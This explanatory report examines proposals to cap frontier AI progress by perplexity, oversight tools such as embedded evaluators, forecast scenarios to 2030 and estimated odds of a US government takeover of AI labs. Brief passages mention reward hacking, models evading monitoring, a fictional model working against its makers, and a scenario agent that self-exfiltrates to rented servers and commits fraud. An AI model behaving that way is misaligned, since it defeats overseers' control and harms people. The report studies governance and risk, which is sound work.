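A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. A lab could pass the first limit only if people could still monitor what the model was doing.

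OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had explained a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining. To measure the result, researchers give the model N tokens of text it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each correct token:

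log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

A lower figure means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. A recent model that scored about 0.76, equivalent to 47%, began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. He wants labs to agree on a limit that none will cross until monitoring reaches a specific milestone.

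Published figures of this kind can reveal a change in pace. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A lab would need about three years to get from 0.76 to the range that worries Pachocki at the old rate, but only five or six months at the new one. The figures don't show what caused the change. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent to automation.

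### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

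| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also thinks labs could easily manipulate the measure once it became a limit. And a cap on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want.

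Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between labs, since each uses its own test data. He and Kaplan therefore disagree less about the facts than about how to use an imperfect measure. Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but OpenAI proposes to combine it with other evaluations. Kaplan would rely on tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, resident auditors and a waiting period.

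### What officials would learn about automated research

Older proposals relied on counting chips. Belfield suggested that auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A late answer might mean the chip was in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditors would learn nothing else about what the chip was doing. He warned that his proposals would make much less sense if progress came from better algorithms instead of computing power.

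Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Biden's 2023 executive order used that number as its reporting threshold, so a rule with the same threshold would miss them today. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵.

| Measure | What officials would see | What they could miss |
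|---|---|---|
| Chip audits | Large training runs | Gains from better algorithms |
| Risk assessments | The lab's plans for a model, before it starts work | Anything the lab leaves out |
| Tests and audits | What an internal model can do on the day of the test | How fast research moves between tests |
| Embedded evaluators | How much of the research AI does, and who checks it | Whatever the lab keeps from them as a trade secret |
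| Waiting period | When a stronger model is ready to join the research | Improvements too small to trigger the rule |
| Perplexity limits | The quality of each pretrained model | Gains from reinforcement learning, and AI's share of the work |

Embedded evaluators would reveal the most, but only if the law made them report to an agency that could act. At present they can publish only what the lab allows. OpenAI's plan is the weakest here because it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from a test on the company's private code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

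If Congress passed all five of Amodei's principles and a capable agency enforced them, officials could watch automated research and stop it, but they couldn't choose what the labs built. An official who mainly feared an accident would then have little reason to want the government to take over the labs, but one who wanted to beat China to a particular weapon would have as much reason as before.

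## How the years to 2030 could run with the labs still private

Several forecasters have written detailed stories about the coming years, and the labs stay private in most of them. In some, officials don't grasp what the labs have built. In others, the government gets what it wants by licensing the labs or putting officials on their boards. Some of these stories are now old enough to check against events.

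### A private path written in 2025

The fullest account is *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, which the blogger L Rudolf L published in February 2025. In his story, the labs need officials' help with grid connections, building permits and chip tariffs, and they want the money and prestige of Pentagon contracts. By 2026 this has led to an unspoken bargain in which a lab will very probably do whatever the government hints it should.

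In L Rudolf L's scenario, automated research arrives in 2027, when Anthropic finishes Claude Epic, a model that can do almost everything the company's researchers and engineers do. Anthropic's leaders regard it as AGI and brief Trump and other senior officials late in the year, but the officials are unimpressed. They think the big change came earlier, when AI learned to program, and for years the models have been too clever for most people to tell apart. OpenAI and Google also tell them that the industry has mostly reached AGI already. OpenAI plays down the milestone because Altman wants self-improvement, if it works, to go as far as possible before the government gets involved.

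AI begins to improve itself in 2028, but the process doesn't accelerate out of control. AI is by then far better than people at any short research task. Progress still depends on expensive experiments, though, and the AI's judgement about which ideas to pursue is not vastly better than a person's. In 2030 people still make the strategic decisions in companies and governments, although OpenAI has got rid of almost all its staff.

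One reader replied that, by his calculations, superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the same point, even allowing for the shortage of chips. L Rudolf L's path therefore depends on research following something like the slow course.

### What has come true so far

Many of the story's technical predictions for 2025 and 2026 were good. L Rudolf L expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. He also expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, and in November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He imagined Anthropic keeping its largest model for internal use and becoming 60% more productive with it by mid-2026. The 60% figure is within the range METR later estimated for the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, although speed of progress and staff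 productivity are different measures.

He has been wrong about investment so far. In his story, investors lose enthusiasm for AI near the end of 2026, when in fact Anthropic completed the largest share sale on record.

His prediction that labs would follow hints was half right. OpenAI followed them over GPT-5.6, but Anthropic did not over Fable or the Pentagon's terms. He also expected AI to enter American politics in 2026 without becoming a top issue. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voter backlash in November's elections.

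L Rudolf L's most important error was to think that AI would make software safer overall and that the problem of hacking would probably solve itself. Instead, alarm about Mythos gave Washington more control over the labs by summer 2026 than he had expected.

The same events make his unimpressed officials somewhat more plausible. Real officials reacted within weeks to a model that could hack, but they have not acted on automated research. A model that is excellent at research and does nothing frightening might get the same polite reception as Claude Epic.

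### Could the labs outgrow the government?

Another reader of the story argued that if nobody nationalised Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and they kept their freedom of action, the companies would in effect replace the US government, because they would control the robots that could enforce their will.

L Rudolf L answered that politicians, for all their flaws, are good at recognising a serious threat to their power, and that there is only one government but several competing labs. The reader was not persuaded, because he expected the government to become less competent over the next 10 to 15 years and too many people in American politics to be able to block a decision. He thought that by the time a company could credibly automate everyone's job, it could also build an automated army, and that officials would always be reacting to the company's previous move. He also expected AI to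 be persuasive enough to convince the public that the companies were the more legitimate rulers.

Most of this concerns the 2030s, and it requires more robots than any company could build by 2030. But L Rudolf L's reply is a problem for his own forecast, because if politicians can recognise a threat to their power, the labs' success is a reason to expect a government takeover. The labs would be safest while officials still underestimate them. His point about competition is stronger, because rivals would be eager to help officials against a lab that tried to defy the government.

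### What governments do in other scenarios

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives officials a larger part. An invented lab called OpenBrain automates its research during 2027. After China steals the weights of one of its models, the White House discusses nationalising the company, but advisers warn that this would destroy what makes it productive, and the president settles for stricter security. Later that year the public learns from a leaked memo that the newest model may be working against its makers. Officials join a committee that oversees the company. They consider replacing its chief executive but drop the idea when employees protest. In one of the two endings, the government uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the rival labs' chips to OpenBrain.

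That ending is close to nationalisation even though the shareholders keep the company, because officials share in decisions about its research. *AI 2027* also has a fair record so far. It predicted the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026 and something like the fight over Fable, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

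*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves and whether one actor or several control it. Each has two endings. In "Arms race", a leading lab shows the National Security Council in mid-2026 that its model has found unknown flaws in widely used software. The president responds with a secret project, known to only 200 people, that brings the three best labs into government-owned data centres with no outside connection. The real government saw a very similar demonstration from Mythos in April 2026, and as far as outsiders know, the result was a voluntary 30-day review.

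| Scenario | Strongest step by the US government | Who trains the best models | Nationalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A History of the Future* | Hints, permits and subsidies | Private labs | No |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Joint committee, and rivals' chips moved to one lab | One private lab | Borderline |
| CFG, "Plateau" | In one ending, a ban on publishing the weights of large models | Private labs | No |
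| CFG, "Big AI" | Limits on models that anyone can download | Five large companies | No |
| CFG, "Diplomacy" | Limits on releases, then licences under a treaty in one ending | Private labs | No |
| CFG, "Arms race" | Secret project in state-owned data centres | Three labs working with the state | Yes, if officials direct the work |
| CFG, "Take-off" | Officials on company boards | Private "national champions" | No |
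| Plan A | Joint control of chips with China | Existing companies | No |

The labs end up in a state project in only one of these stories, "Arms race", where both governments believe that AI will decide wars and neither can check what the other is doing. AI improves itself fastest in "Take-off", but both governments there consider state-run projects too cumbersome and instead give their best companies chips, subsidies and classified data. The labs accept officials on their boards because they prefer partnership to regulation. In "Diplomacy", the labs stay private even after an AI agent copies itself to rented servers in 2027 and makes about $140,000, mostly by fraud and theft. The president asks companies to pause new deployments, and one ending leads to a 2031 treaty under which licensed private firms accept inspections and pay a 25% tax. The stories were chosen for variety, so the number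 of private endings doesn't show how likely one is.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is a recommendation that describes what would happen if the United States made only good decisions. Washington concludes from several alarming AI models that it has lost control, and the president proposes joint regulation to China. The two countries send all new chips to licensed data centres and trace existing chips, 98.5% of which Plan A estimates they could find. Inspectors from each country then monitor the other's data centres, using technology that would take one or two years to develop.

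Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train and sell models, but only up to a limit on ability that both governments would raise at the same time. Plan A estimates that a country secretly using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to build something decisive. Plan A shows that governments could take extremely strict control of AI without taking over a lab. The plan requires a president who wants such a deal, and in September Trump refused even to slow American development.

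### 2027: Congress looks inside the labs

None of these scenarios starts from the situation in December 2026. For the labs to stay private from now to 2030, AI would probably have to keep speeding up research without causing an intelligence explosion, and the United States and China would have to avoid a war.

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by Wiblin's count, and *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cites an estimate of about 255 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need only four Republican senators, and several Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, already want Congress to act on AI. The president's veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republicans in the Senate and about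 35 in the House would have to vote against Trump. After the election he said, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026).

This arithmetic makes Congress very unlikely to nationalise a lab by statute before 2029 unless Trump wants it to. It also protects the labs from strict regulation, which Trump opposes.

**Automation.** Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August 2026. Suppose AI leads more than half of the research at the top labs by the end of 2027, while people still choose the questions and check the answers.

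**The government would demand** to know what the labs don't disclose. Congress can do a good deal about this without Trump's signature. Wiblin suggests that committees make company staff testify under oath about which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Congress could also fund the Commerce Department's testing centre through the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto. Compulsory security for model weights, and perhaps protection for whistleblowers, might win enough Republican votes to override a veto. The labs could accept all of this, and Amodei has already asked for more.

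This path would end if a witness gave an answer that shocked everyone, for example by revealing that a lab automated its research months ago and is several generations ahead of anything it has released.

Even after a serious incident, nationalisation would not be the obvious response. Wiblin expects that many politicians would come to see interfering with AI companies as good in itself, and that their slogan would be "ban superintelligence". The president would prefer nationalisation to a ban only if he wanted the work to continue, most probably because of China.

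### 2028: automated research in an election year

Suppose OpenAI roughly meets its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, and AI can take a research project from idea to result. Staff would decide which of thousands of projects get chips. Progress might be three or four times as fast as in 2024, with the shortage of chips limiting the gain.

Officials who understood this would want better protection for the weights, because anyone who stole them would get an automated research department. They would also want a say over when a lab may use a new model to build the next one. On the private path, the labs agree to both. Intelligence agencies help guard the data centres and vet key staff, and the labs promise to wait some weeks before using a much stronger model for research, as Anthropic already plans to do for 14 days. A lab that broke the promise could expect trouble from officials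 over its next release.

The presidential election in November is the other reason for officials to wait. Trump can't run again, and both parties will be choosing new leaders. Mesa describes the Democrats as unsettled about what they stand for after November 2026, when at least five House and Senate candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America won and moderates took Senate seats in states that Trump had carried. L Rudolf L predicted a fight within the Democratic Party in 2028 between technocrats and populists hostile to AI. He expected the populists to do better, but thought a strong economy would help the Republicans keep the presidency.

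If the populists win the nomination, public ownership of the labs could be in a major party's programme for the first time. The poll that found 69% support for a public half-share suggests the party would not lose many votes over this. But a candidate who promised public ownership would still have to win the election and then get a bill through the Senate.

Proof that China had stolen a leading model could end private control of the labs' most sensitive research in 2028, especially between the election and the inauguration on 20 January 2029. An outgoing president would not have to face voters again, so he could order that research into government facilities and leave the lawsuits to his successor. In 1952 the Supreme Court took about two months to stop Truman's seizure of the steel mills. That was fast for a court, but a similar delay would give officials enough time to copy a lab's weights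 and methods.

### 2029: a new president

Trump loses his veto when his term ends in January 2029. Senators elected in 2026 serve until January 2033, so a Democratic president would have a good chance of working with a friendly Senate. A Republican president might be less devoted to free markets than Trump's advisers have been. Either could sign a law that Trump would have vetoed, including one that nationalised a lab.

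By this time AI would be doing nearly all the routine research, while perhaps a few hundred people at each lab made the judgement calls. The new government would most likely demand permanent legal authority over the models that labs use internally. The labs might welcome a law by then, after two and a half years of depending on unpredictable decisions by a few officials. The law could require a licence for the largest training runs and place examiners inside each company.

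Congress would also face pressure to give the public a share of the profits. It could do this with a tax or non-voting shares, whereas Senator Sanders's fund would take voting shares and end private control. Webull points out that his list of targets includes xAI, which is now a division of the rocket company SpaceX. The government would then own half of a company that launches its military satellites, and moderate senators might see that as a reason to drop the voting shares.

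A financial crash is the event most likely to end the labs' private ownership in 2029, because they would still have to pay for computing power they ordered in more optimistic years. If investors stopped lending to several labs at once, a new administration might rescue them by taking majority stakes in its first months, as Obama's did with General Motors. Schneier and Sanders have already proposed a plan for that situation.

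### 2030: fewer people to persuade

If progress followed the slow course in the earlier example, the labs' software would be about 30 times as efficient at the end of 2030 as in late 2026. AI systems would run research for days or weeks without help, and people would set the goals and investigate surprises. The threat of mass resignations, which had protected the labs for years, would be much weaker.

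By then, officials would be used to seeing every model before its release. They might start asking for particular models, such as one that could defend the whole electricity grid against automated attacks. A private lab could build it under contract, and the armed forces could run it in data centres the government already owned. Any lab would be free to refuse the contract, in which case officials could ask another.

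If talks with China had gone well, the two governments might also be testing the kind of inspections Plan A describes. The monitoring technology could be ready by 2030 if serious work began by 2028. A verified limit on both countries would remove much of the fear that drives the "Arms race" scenario.

Private control would be most likely to end if a lab refused a government request in an emergency. Suppose one lab had pulled far ahead, the armed forces depended on its models, and it refused a request during a crisis over Taiwan. Officials could not switch suppliers or wait for a court, and the company would no longer have thousands of irreplaceable employees. Aschenbrenner's argument is most convincing in this situation, though the situation would arise two years later than he predicted.

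The path could also end without a takeover if AI stops improving, as in CFG's "Plateau", or if a treaty freezes its development. The labs are therefore more likely to stay private than to follow the path described here.

### What forecasters expect

Prediction platforms have asked about a government takeover since before the events of 2026. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) opened in June 2025 and drew 82 forecasters. Kalshi, where people bet real money, asks whether the government will take "operational control" of a private AI company or project, and PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026) recorded the odds. Manifold, which uses play money, asked about single companies in *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* and *Will the US government take control of Anthropic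 or its major technologies*, and separated "hard" from "soft" nationalisation in *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*.

| Event | Platform | Deadline | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government takes control of any US AI company or project | Metaculus | Before 2029 | 20% | November 2025 |
| US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project | Kalshi, from PredictMarketCap | Before 2030 | 37% | 18 March 2026 |
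| US government takes control of OpenAI or its major technologies | Manifold | Before 2030 | 21% | February 2026 |
| US government takes control of Anthropic or its major technologies | Manifold | Before 2030 | 23% | April 2026 |
| "Hard nationalization" of any frontier AI company | Manifold | By 1 January 2030 | 47% | September 2025 |
| "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company | Manifold | By 1 January 2030 | 78% | September 2025 |

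These forecasts are only moderately reliable. The 47% and 78% come from about nine traders, and a similar Metaculus question, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, had two forecasters. The Kalshi price fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April 2026 and returned to 43% two days later, and Octagon AI (2026) found no news to explain either move. A single essay, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, raised Manifold's forecast for OpenAI by 15 points, according to the market's chart.

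The questions also define a takeover differently. Manifold's requires "direct managerial authority" that is dominant but need not be complete, which is close to control of a lab's research. The Kalshi and Metaculus questions cover any AI company or project, so the seizure of a small start-up might count. All the forecasts predate the summer of 2026, when the government showed how much it could get without a takeover, and the Kalshi price comes from the weeks after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Forecasts made today might well be lower.

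The most detailed estimates come from a workshop on a slightly different question, reported in IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Forecasters and subject experts assumed that the United States would be the first to develop AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, and would do so by 2035. On average, the forecasters gave a 28% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it, and the experts gave 40%. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%.

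Most of the combined 34% came from a government-led consortium (14%) and a single private contractor (9%). The rest came from a government laboratory (4%), a nationalised company (4%) and legal compulsion of a private company (3%). So even people who thought a state-led project fairly likely put the chance of the government creating one by seizing or compelling a company at only about 7%. That is closer to a minimum, because a consortium could also count as nationalisation if officials ran the labs' research.

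### From a yearly chance to four years

If the chance of a takeover each year is p, given that none has happened before, the chance of going four years without one is (1 − p)⁴.

| Chance of a takeover each year | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 92% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 66% |

Someone who thinks a takeover unlikely in any given year may therefore still have to expect a substantial chance of one by the end of 2030. Metaculus's 20% forecast is equivalent to about 7% a year, Manifold's 21% for OpenAI to 6%, and Kalshi's 37% to 11%.

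The yearly chance of nationalisation is unlikely to stay constant, because AI will be doing more of the research and Trump's veto will end. Suppose the chance is 1% in 2027, 3% in 2028, 6% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. The labs then have an 83% chance of staying private through 2030, about the same as with a steady 4.5% a year. But more than three-quarters of the risk falls in the last two years, so a 2027 without nationalisation would be weak evidence that the labs will stay private.

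### Trigger, need and execution

Another way to estimate the risk is to split a takeover into the steps it requires. Something must alarm the government, officials must conclude that nothing short of a takeover will do, and they must then succeed in carrying it out before the end of 2030:

P(takeover) = P(trigger) × P(judged need, given a trigger) × P(success, given a decision)

With illustrative guesses for the United States of 0.5 for a serious trigger within four years, 0.3 for need and 0.4 for success, the result is 6%. A trigger seems about as likely as not, given how many alarming incidents there were in 2026. The figure for need is lower because officials answered all of those incidents with milder measures. Success is uncertain because of the law, the price and the staff.

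The answer comes from multiplying the inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. The input that matters most is therefore the one that reasonable people disagree about most. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.3 | 3.6% | 0.8 | 9.6% |
| Judged need | 0.1 | 2% | 0.7 | 14% |
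| Success | 0.2 | 3% | 0.7 | 10.5% |

The estimate is most sensitive to judged need. Someone who thinks release controls and contracts will satisfy officials might put it at 0.1, while someone who expects the danger to come from research inside the labs might put it at 0.7. The Cairo Review likewise treats full state control as dependent on how each government perceives the risk. Judged need is also the input that policy can change most easily. If a law put independent examiners in every lab and judged need fell from 0.3 to 0.15, the chance of a takeover would halve to 3%. That chance is 0.6% with all three inputs at their low values and 39% with all three at their high values, which is slightly above the Kalshi price.

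The calculation treats all triggers alike, which probably makes the answer too low. A catastrophe would make officials more likely to want a takeover and Congress more likely to permit one. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe trigger, with need at 0.6 and success at 0.7, and a 40% chance of only a moderate one, with need at 0.2 and success at 0.3. The severe case contributes 4.2% and the moderate case 2.4%, for a total of 6.6%. In this example, severe triggers are a fifth of all triggers but account for almost two-thirds of the chance that the government takes over a lab.
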